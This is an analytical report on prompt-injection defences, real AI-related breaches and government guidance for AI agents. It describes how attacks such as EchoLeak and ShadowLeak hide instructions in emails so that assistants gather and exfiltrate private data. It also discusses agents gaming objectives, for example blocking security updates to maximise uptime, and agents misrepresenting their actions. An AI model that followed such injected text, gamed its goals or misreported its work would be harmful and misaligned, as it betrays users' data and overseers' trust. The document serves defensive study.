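3. Developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary program that attackers trick into misusing its privileges, but they can't repair this one.
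4. They should therefore assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use the model's tools, and limit those tools with safeguards that aren't language models. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

The second step doesn't strictly follow from the first. A model without a built-in boundary offers no guarantee, but it might still learn the distinction well enough to fail very rarely. David C hedges here, but later writes more flatly that the risk "can't be mitigated". Experiments are needed to find out how close training and filters can get to a fix.

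### Twelve defences under attack

The post links to one such set of experiments, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences. Ten were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content for themselves. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the defended system responds and revises the attack.

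They automated this in three ways, using gradients, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives results for eight of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
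|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The system repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
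| MELON | The system runs again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

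These are worst-case results. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when attacking detectors they let the search use each detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. They also caution that the rates aren't comparable across defences. The study shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in practice. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited layer, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. David C similarly recommends marking data as a way to make attacks harder, citing the Microsoft paper that introduced Spotlighting.

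### Better models, repeated attempts

Models themselves have become more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant checking email. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

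About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so the rates probably overstate what an outsider could achieve with one message. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers had repeated the contest several times by August 2026.

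A low success rate per attempt is only limited reassurance when attackers can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some cases evidently resist repeated attack. A database query that failed in 63% of cases after a hundred tries would still be unacceptable. OpenAI also says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

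These results support a qualified version of David C's second step. Training has made attacks much less likely to succeed, and newer models may do better still, but no published result comes close to the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

### Defences by design

For the fourth step, David C points to two papers from 2025 that share some authors. The first, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL. The second, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects.

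Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, and an attacker has put an instruction in a calendar invitation. Going by the account of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the request would proceed as follows:

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: read the calendar, format the entries, email them to the boss.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the calendar entries and extracts the text.
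3. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan and labels each piece of data with its origin.
4. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it checks the labels against a policy, for example on who may receive calendar data.

The attacker can corrupt the text of the schedule but can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient. This design is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query, because the planning model fixes the structure of the task before the untrusted text is read.

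Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns of this kind, all of which make the system less flexible. In the simplest, a customer service model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results, so it can link to a customer's last order but can't answer questions about it. In another, a separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

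They consider this second pattern suitable for screening CVs, one of their ten case studies. If each model reads one CV and returns only a score, hidden text can't change another candidate's score or make the system send an email. It can still raise the cheating candidate's own score, which is the harm in David C's example. Restricting tools doesn't prevent this because the harm is a wrong score, so a recruiter would need another check, such as a person who reads the shortlisted CVs.

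### What these defences cost

Researchers usually measure the drawbacks on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as paying a bill while its tools return data containing an attacker's instruction. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that the system completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without a defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes these drawbacks as "comparatively modest" and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

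Later results are much less favourable. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models. Their automated attacker learns only whether an injection succeeded and gets six rounds of revision. The table shows their results for CaMeL, with task completion measured without an attack.

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: CaMeL |
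|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agents completed between a third and three-fifths fewer tasks. The models may explain part of the gap from the designers' figures, since the designers got their 77% with OpenAI's larger o3. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which did best without a defence, lost the most percentage points, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily lose less. CaMeL looks like a poor trade for Claude-Haiku-4.5, because a company would lose over 40% of the completed tasks to lower attack success from 1.8% to 0.5%. The company might still accept that for an agent that can move money, especially since a better-funded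 attacker could succeed more than 1.8% of the time without the defence.

On GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack got through 28.0% of the time. The filter also cut task completion from 66.7% to 43.9% because it removed harmless content that the agent needed.

Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of privileges, did better on the same model. It held the adaptive attack's success rate to 7.7%, and task completion fell only to 63.2%. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, however, completion fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a similar problem with versions of CaMeL and Progent that its researchers adapted for agents that issue shell commands. Neither version clearly reduced attacks, and Progent lowered usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers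 limit these conclusions to their own adaptations.

Filters are also weakest on open-ended requests. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves for outside content to decide. Their most open category includes requests such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the whole task. If the user has told the agent to take instructions from a web page, an attacker's instruction can look just like a genuine one, and sanitising the page by removing instructions would also remove the task.

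The design-based defences have not yet faced attacks as strong as those that broke the other twelve. Ma and colleagues point out that Nasr and colleagues tested none of them, and the attacker in Ma's study had a small budget. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent still worked against an adaptive attack, which succeeded 2.6% of the time. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, down from 25.8% without Progent. But the study used one small model and one handwritten attack template. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also describes a gap in CaMeL when several agents work together, because one agent can pass an injected instruction to another agent's planning model, which treats it as trusted.

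### An AI-specific diagnosis and a familiar cure

David C's explanation of prompt injection applies only to language models, but Narisetty and colleagues trace much of the defence against it to ideas from the 1970s. These include least privilege and the reference monitor, a small component that checks every access against a policy. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs on seL4, an operating-system kernel, and can call only the functions that a careful author would grant for the task. The kernel can enforce that limit without understanding language.

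This gives some support to critics who call the guidance ordinary IT security. The April 2024 guide from NSA and its partners already recommended the main controls, least privilege and logging of the system's inputs and outputs, but didn't connect either to prompt injection. For that it recommended sanitising, the remedy a web developer would think of first. David C wrote his post because he had met many security professionals who assumed that prompt injection was conceptually similar to SQL injection. The right controls were already known, but choosing between them required knowledge of language models.

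That knowledge also changes how strictly a team should apply least privilege. David C's rule is that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. He takes this from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a software developer who named the attack in 2022. Under the substitution test, the rule is an adapted control. A language model that reads a stranger's message might come under the stranger's control, whereas an ordinary mail program that displays the message doesn't, so there is little reason to reduce the mail program's privileges.

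He adapts his advice on logging in a similar way. He suggests recording the model's full input and output where needed, along with its use of tools. Attackers will probably have to refine their wording, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### What changed by May 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, again including the UK NCSC, are more careful in the agent guide. They write that strong input controls "can partially mitigate" many common risks. They recommend sanitising all agent inputs and adding prompt injection filters and "semantic analysis", but don't explain why the protection is only partial or how well a filter should perform. The NCSC resources they list don't include David C's post, which was published five months earlier.

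Keeping these measures as one layer is reasonable, provided that the filter doesn't block too much legitimate work. Some of the other advice again relies on the model to make a distinction that David C says it doesn't make. For example, the agencies recommend a clear "instruction hierarchy" in the prompt. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, a model trained to follow such a hierarchy, in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete success.

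The agencies also recommend measures that would work even if the model were fooled. They advise developers to define explicit control flows that keep an agent within its authorised actions. These resemble the fixed plans in the patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The agencies also advise having a person approve high-impact actions in advance, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones.

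The agencies advise giving an agent only the privileges its task requires, which is looser than David C's rule. An assistant that answers email has to read the inbox and send messages, so the agencies' advice allows both, and a stranger's email could still lead the assistant to forward private correspondence. Under David C's rule, the assistant would lose access to the rest of the inbox and the ability to send while it handled the stranger's message. It could still draft a reply for the user to check and send.

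## How deployed AI systems have been attacked

Researchers have shown that hostile text can manipulate many AI systems, but the best-documented real attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly began in more familiar ways, such as with a leaked key or a tampered software package. This pattern fits Schneier's expectation that attackers would get in through the conventional software around a model, though it may also reflect which attacks people notice.

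### Leaked keys and open storage

In March 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a file containing an API key, a kind of password that programs use to reach an online service. GitGuardian, which scans public code for such secrets, found the key on 2 March and emailed the employee. The key still worked two months later, when an independent researcher, Philippe Caturegli, found it. According to KrebsOnSecurity, anyone with the key could have queried private models that appeared to be custom-made for internal data from Musk's companies.

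The security firm Wiz found leaked credentials at 65% of the private companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI firms, according to Apostol's *Two-Thirds of Top AI 50 Companies Leaked Sensitive Data on GitHub*. Wiz searched the companies' current files, old versions of their code, deleted copies and automated logs. Without a similar figure for other software companies, we can't tell whether AI firms are unusually careless.

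The AI platform 302.ai left a whole storage area open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that Cybernews researchers found 17.6 million files there, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. The researchers did not confirm any malicious access.

Together AI, which runs models for other companies, had customer prompts stolen after an AI coding agent put a credential in a public repository, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. An outsider used the credential to download samples of the prompts that customers had sent to three models, then tried out the secrets in them. Although an AI agent exposed the credential, the theft required no knowledge of machine learning.

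The attack on LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface, affected far more organisations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (August 2026) mentions more than 2,500. It reports that the attackers needed no exploit, because a compromised security scanner exposed the cloud keys of anyone who installed the package.

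These attackers used old methods, but some of what they wanted was new. Prompts can contain source code, passwords and private documents. Keys to AI services are valuable because a thief can run expensive models on the victim's account. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have been stealing access tokens for this purpose. After a breach, Braintrust told customers to replace the AI provider keys they had stored with it. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool a company adopts "becomes a credential warehouse".

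### Prompt theft at three providers

A breach can also go unnoticed for months. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes an experiment in which his team at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains the method:

1. The team created a unique secret, such as a password or the access key to an empty cloud account.
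2. It put that secret in one prompt and sent the prompt to one provider.
3. It watched the systems that the secret appeared to open.
4. If someone tried the secret, the team knew which provider's service had leaked the prompt.

Security teams have long planted decoys like these in files and databases. Here the decoys revealed intruders at three providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that none of the three knew about the intrusions until Dragos told them, although the earliest dated from mid-July. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers, removed three of them from its platform on 22 November.

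The decoys showed where a prompt had leaked, but they couldn't by themselves show how the intruder got in. Prompts also leaked without a break-in. Some resellers read or passed on the prompts they handled, even when the sender had asked for no data to be kept, and no defence inside the model would have prevented this.

### Hostile emails and altered model files

The best-known AI-specific case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search an organisation's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found it in 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the parts of the attack:

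1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant.
2. Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions.
3. It gathers other data that the employee can see.
4. It puts the data into a web request that the attacker can observe.

*EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of a flaw in a Microsoft product that attackers could exploit without an employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper's subtitle calls the exploit "real-world", which is accurate only in that the product was in real use, since Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

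*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a related leak in its own business assistant by no longer displaying links. This doesn't stop a model from following a stranger's instructions, but it removes one way for data to get out. EchoLeak also used an AI-specific weakness to reach the data and then sent it out by ordinary means.

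ShadowLeak was a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

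Attackers can also tamper with model files. In 2026 the consultancy ControlPlane demonstrated an attack on a model's tokenizer, the component that converts text into tokens and back, but it did not report any real use of the attack. By altering the tokenizer, an attacker can change what the model reads or what the user receives. The attack works even on models distributed in the safetensors format, which prevents weights files from running hidden code. It also survives fine-tuning, so any model built from the altered one inherits the problem.

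### The advice that applied

The table matches each case to the closest advice in the joint guidance. The judgements in the last column are this report's own, not the agencies'.

| Case | Status | Closest advice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI key | Exposure | Credentials that expire when a job ends (2026) | Would have shortened the two months in which the key worked |
| 302.ai storage | Exposure | Enforce access controls (2024) | Would have kept outsiders out |
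| Together AI | Real attack | Expiring credentials and least privilege for agents (2026) | Would have limited what the credential opened, and for how long |
| LiteLLM | Real attack | Verify signatures; check suppliers (2024) | Uncertain, since attackers sometimes publish through a project's official channel |
| Three providers | Real attacks | Hold AI suppliers to the standards for other software (2023) | Limited, since a supplier can't report a breach it doesn't know about |
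| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Sanitise inputs; least privilege (2024) | Sanitising might have caught some wordings; narrower access would have reduced the loss |
| ShadowLeak | Demonstration | Log inputs and outputs (2024) | Would have given OpenAI evidence, but not the victim |
| Altered tokenizer | Demonstration | Publish hashes (2023); inspect imported models (2024) | A hash would reveal later changes, but not a file that was malicious from the start |

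The agencies' advice for the keys and the open storage is clear and would probably have worked, but it was familiar long before they repeated it for AI. These cases support the agencies' emphasis on ordinary controls, but also the critics' complaint that repeating such advice does little for companies that already ignore it.

The advice on the two email attacks is less precise, and some of it addresses the wrong reader. The April 2024 guide is not written for companies that only subscribe to Copilot. These companies can restrict which documents the assistant may search, but only Microsoft can change how Copilot handles a retrieved email or an outgoing request.

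### Microsoft's red team and IBM's survey

Individual cases can't show how common each kind of flaw is. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out on over 100 of the company's products by October 2024.

The team found both ordinary software flaws and flaws specific to AI. One product processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could potentially reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, as they would have done in any other application. In other operations, the team hid instructions in documents to change a model's behaviour and extract private data.

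In one operation, testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the system's internal functions. They then used another injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A model that resisted the injections would have stopped this attack, and a rule against running scripts written by the model might have too.

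Bullwinkel and colleagues say that simple, handwritten attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They also complain that many discussions of AI security overlook existing vulnerabilities. Their experience shows that both these and AI-specific flaws occur in real products, but they don't count the flaws by type, so we can't tell which is more common.

IBM's annual study (IBM, 2026), which the Ponemon Institute conducted, covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, up from 13% in the previous study (IBM, 2025). The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%), which IBM describes as weaknesses in the surrounding systems.

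If those percentages refer to the organisations with an AI breach, the figure for each cause is based on only about 33 reports. The first category is also ambiguous, because IBM's label covers both stealing a plug-in's password and planting instructions in the text the plug-in returns. The cloud misconfiguration category is clearer evidence of ordinary flaws.

Newspapers often repeat another of IBM's figures, that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 40% of organisations used any access controls on their AI models, so many of the 92% would have lacked them whatever caused the breach. IBM also sells security products, so it benefits from a finding that companies need more controls.

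### Prompt injection in the incident data

About 29 practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk of applications built on language models, but it came twelfth in an analysis of 6,639 public incident records. Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the two rankings in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a study of the risk list published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that also publishes lists of common software flaws. Three language models sorted the records into categories, and the researchers corrected the counts for errors they had measured by hand.

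Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and reach the public record. Another possible explanation is that about 95% of the records come from vulnerability databases, which mostly list flaws in particular software products rather than attacks. A specific chain like EchoLeak can get an entry, but a model's general tendency to follow hostile text is harder to list. The ranking is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval for prompt injection that runs from fourth to eighteenth. Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many data poisoning cases their method missed.

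Many problems never reach these databases. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on the developer sites Hugging Face and GitHub, and fewer than 0.1% had an official vulnerability number. This suggests that the databases are a poor basis for estimating how often each kind of vulnerability occurs. It doesn't mean that they miss 99.9% of vulnerabilities, because several discussions may concern the same flaw and some may concern no real flaw.

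*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset that separates demonstrations from real harm. The team collected 253 reports about AI agents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 for analysis. Two language models labelled the causes, and a third settled disagreements. A co-author checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label.

Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers (85%), but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in practice. That contrast exaggerates the difference, because 62 of the 72 had no attacker. In many of them, an agent simply deleted or changed the wrong thing. Leaving those out gives a fairer comparison:

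| Group | Incidents | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by researchers | 89 | 76 (85%) |
| Real harm involving an attacker | 10 | At most 2 |
| Attack campaigns in threat reports | 10 | At most 4 |

The last figure comes from subtraction, since Wang and colleagues attribute 82 of the 199 incidents to untrusted instructions, and the other groups account for 78. Prompt injection therefore caused at most six of the twenty real attacks, or 30%. The sample is small, and its selection rules favour AI-specific causes. The researchers excluded incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure, which removes many of the ordinary breaches a full comparison would need.

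They also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran five recent models on them. When the original cause was an untrusted instruction, the models repeated the harm in 0% to 28% of runs, depending on the model. When the cause was a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval, they repeated it in 49% to 73% of runs. Malicious tools were therefore the greater danger for all five models, although the injected text was fixed, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt their wording usually do better. An ordinary hash check would reveal the tools that had changed since approval.

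### Why AI-specific attacks may be undercounted

A successful prompt injection can be harder to notice than a stolen credential, which often leaves a record of an unfamiliar login, or leaked files, which may turn up for sale. The injection can look like an assistant doing its normal work of reading an email and opening a web page, and in a case like ShadowLeak, the victim might have no record of even that. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks using EchoLeak. This is better evidence than silence from customers because Microsoft could examine its own service for signs of an attack, but its strength depends on what Microsoft had logged and how well it could recognise an attack afterwards.

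This difference in visibility is smaller than it appears, because Moore's experiment found ordinary intrusions that three providers had missed. Some of those providers' customers would never have learned that anyone had stolen their prompts. Both kinds of attack are therefore undercounted, and nobody has measured which is undercounted more.

Researchers' choices also affect the record. Someone who finds a new way to manipulate a famous assistant can publish a paper, while finding another storage folder left open to the public attracts less interest. The many demonstrated prompt injections are good evidence that many products have the flaw, but they don't reliably indicate how often criminals use it.

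Attackers also have a reason to try ordinary methods first, since they already have the tools. The security company Plurilock describes a campaign in which attackers searched the internet for poorly protected AI services. The two most active IP addresses had previously been used to exploit hundreds of other known vulnerabilities. Attackers like these will probably keep using leaked keys and misconfigured servers as long as they are easy to find.

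A company that hosts models should therefore secure its keys, storage and software packages first. The small number of recorded attacks is less reassuring for a company whose assistant reads email from strangers and can search private files. Researchers found two ways to steal data through Copilot in less than two years, and an attacker who found another would have little reason to report it.

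## What the guidance says about autonomous agents

In the 2023 guidelines, the UK NCSC and its partners came closest to advising on agents in one item, which told developers to restrict the actions that AI components can trigger. In the April 2024 guide, NSA and its partners treated a model mainly as something to protect. None of their sixteen adapted and AI-only measures limits what a model may do with a company's email or bank account.

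In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published a guide specifically for AI agents. NSA (2026) announced it as a guide to the "unique risks" of agentic AI. The guide lists 108 practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, by a hand count that excludes the appendix and the closing advice on future research. Many of these practices concern passwords, permissions and logs, so the risks may be less unique than NSA suggested.

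### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario. The last column of the table shows the results of the substitution test for the faults in those scenarios.

| Risk group | Scenario | Could ordinary software have the same fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has far more access than it needs | Yes |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up | Yes |
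| Behaviour | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to | Partly: the missing permission check is ordinary, but obeying a casual request in plain English is not |
| Structure | Several agents hand tasks back and forth, accept one another's invented results and pick a malicious tool | Partly: overload is ordinary, but plausible invented results are not |
| Accountability | Several agents make a payment error together and nobody can find its cause | Partly: scattered logs are ordinary, but opaque reasoning is not |

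The patching scenario is a weak example of a behaviour risk. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has write access across the whole file system and obeys someone outside the privileged IT group. Removing its access to the logs would solve the problem without any change to the model, and the agencies recommend this elsewhere in the guide.

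A better example, which involves no attacker, is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that might disable security updates because they cause reboots. This is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Restricting permissions helps less here, since an agent that manages servers may have good reasons to change their update settings.

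For structural risks, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. The recommendation would read the same for a chemical plant, so it counts as ordinary under the substitution test. But the method comes from safety engineering, which is outside both IT security and machine learning, and many security teams have probably never used it.

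### The procurement agent, control by control

In the procurement scenario, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and can use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions trigger no alerts and appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent.

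The agencies refer readers to the practices later in the guide without saying which ones would have helped. Matching them to the scenario gives this:

1. The company should permit only approved tools and versions, and keep verifying them. That would catch a tool whose code had changed, but not an unchanged tool that had begun to pass on false data.
2. It should divide the work between agents with separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The agent that reads suppliers' emails then can't pay anyone, though it could still hand a false invoice to the agent that can.
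3. A central service should check the agent's authorisation at every request and issue credentials for privileged actions only when needed. This removes access that the agent no longer needs. It doesn't stop a fraudulent payment that falls within the agent's permissions.
4. Agents should authenticate their messages to one another and confirm important facts against several sources. Authentication alone wouldn't help, because the false approval really does come from the procurement agent.
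5. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance. Someone who compares the bank details with an earlier invoice would probably notice the fraud, but someone who reads only the agent's summary might not.
6. The logs should record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved. "Procurement agent approved payment" looks normal. An entry showing that the payment details came from a minor scheduling tool would not.

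An auditor would recognise most of this list. Companies have long prevented the clerk who enters an invoice from approving its payment, for much the same reason. The agencies warn of a less familiar attack, in which a tool with few privileges steers an agent that has many by sending "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to the language model. A conventional payments program that expects a date from a scheduling tool will treat any response as a date or reject it, but a language model may follow instructions in the response. The advice to validate tool responses is therefore an adapted control, and it has the same weakness as other attempts to filter instructions out of text.

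### Familiar controls in an unfamiliar setting

Sixteen of the 108 practices appear under the headings on identity management and on privileges and authentication. All sixteen would make sense for an ordinary program that logs in to other systems. They include giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing access to any agent not on it.

Some familiar controls apply to agents almost unchanged. A stolen credential that expires after an hour is useless the next day, whether it belonged to an agent or a backup program. Segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another, works the same way whatever software the intruder has taken over.

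Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to conventional software. A payroll program needs the same few tables every month, and an engineer can identify them by reading its code. But the agencies describe agents as systems that accomplish "underspecified objectives", and an engineer can't list in advance everything such a system will need. An agent asked to resolve a supplier's complaint might need the contract, last year's emails or the delivery records. It will fail at the task if its permissions are too narrow, but broader permissions can expose the company to the same risk as in the procurement scenario.

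The agencies recommend granting privileges for each sub-task and revoking them when it ends. They also forbid agents to change their own privileges, so a central policy service has to decide whether each request is reasonable. The guide gives that service no rules for deciding whether resolving a complaint justifies opening a contract. The principle of least privilege is decades old, but the organisation has to work out for itself how to apply it to a program that chooses its own steps.

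The guide's main text mixes ordinary advice with agent-specific advice, although it lists eighteen general prerequisites separately in Appendix A. Least privilege, sandboxing (running software in a contained environment), threat modelling, supply chain checks and incident response plans appear in both the appendix and the main text.

The two entries on threat modelling show what a useful division might look like. The agencies recommend MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against conventional systems, in the appendix and MITRE ATLAS, its counterpart for AI, in the main text. A team that already knows how to model threats can keep its method and add ATLAS. However, the agencies later say that ATLAS focuses on language models and that some attacks unique to agents "may not be fully captured". Their reading list includes a closer match, OWASP's top ten risks for agentic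 applications, but the entry on threat modelling doesn't mention it.

### Advice with no ordinary counterpart

The AI-only advice is mostly in the sections on training and testing. To address specification gaming, the agencies recommend "reward modelling" and adversarial testing, including security constraints alongside performance goals. Reward modelling means building the score that training is designed to raise, often by training a second model to produce it.

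A simple score shows why the constraints matter. Suppose a developer trains a server-management agent by awarding one point for every hour the server is running. A 30-day month has 720 hours, and four security updates each require a reboot of half an hour:

- An agent that installs the updates scores 720 − 2 = 718.
- An agent that blocks them scores 720.

Training would favour the agent that blocks updates. If the developer subtracts ten points for each missing update, blocking updates scores 720 − 40 = 680, and installing them becomes the better choice. But the penalty removes only a shortcut that the developer has thought of, so testers also need to look for others. A company that buys its agent can't change the training score, but it can run the agent on a copy of a server and see what happens to the update settings.

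"Goal drift" is a change in what an agent is trying to achieve, for example during a long task. The agencies advise operators to compare the agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. Software commonly checks a server's settings against an approved list in a similar way, and that comparison is exact because each setting either matches or doesn't. An agent's objectives are usually written in ordinary language. If "resolve customers' complaints" becomes "reduce the number of open complaints", the change could be a harmless rewording, or it could allow the agent to close complaints unread. Telling the difference requires judgement, and the agencies don't say who or what should make it.

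The written objective may also be a poor guide to what the agent does. The agencies acknowledge that an agent can misrepresent its actions, and they recommend a separate check of whether its behaviour matches its stated intentions. Fraud investigators similarly compare what people say with what they do, but the check doesn't apply to conventional software, which produces no statements of intent.

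The advice most clearly specific to AI is about tool descriptions. An agent usually chooses a tool by reading a short description of what it does, and the agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. One currency converter might be described as "converts currencies at daily rates", and another as "the most accurate converter, always use this first". The agencies recommend a standard format without persuasive language. In conventional software, a programmer has already chosen which function to call, so persuasive documentation can't change what the program does.

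This advice is easy to follow, but the publisher of a malicious tool has an incentive to keep the boastful wording. The company that deploys the agent would therefore have to rewrite the descriptions itself, and even a plainly worded description can be false.

The agencies also want testers to collect several outputs for the same prompt and select the best, to find out what an agent can do. If an agent takes a dangerous action in one run out of a hundred, a single test has a 1% chance of revealing it, while a hundred independent tests have about a 63% chance. Testers of conventional software also repeat tests, especially for faults that depend on timing, but they rarely have to ask whether the program was performing at its best.

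### Low-risk tasks and high-stakes controls

In the guide's introduction, the agencies say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They later recommend human approval, along with agreement among several agents, for "high stakes actions". They give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need a person's approval. It is unclear why an agent limited to low-risk work would be able to do either.

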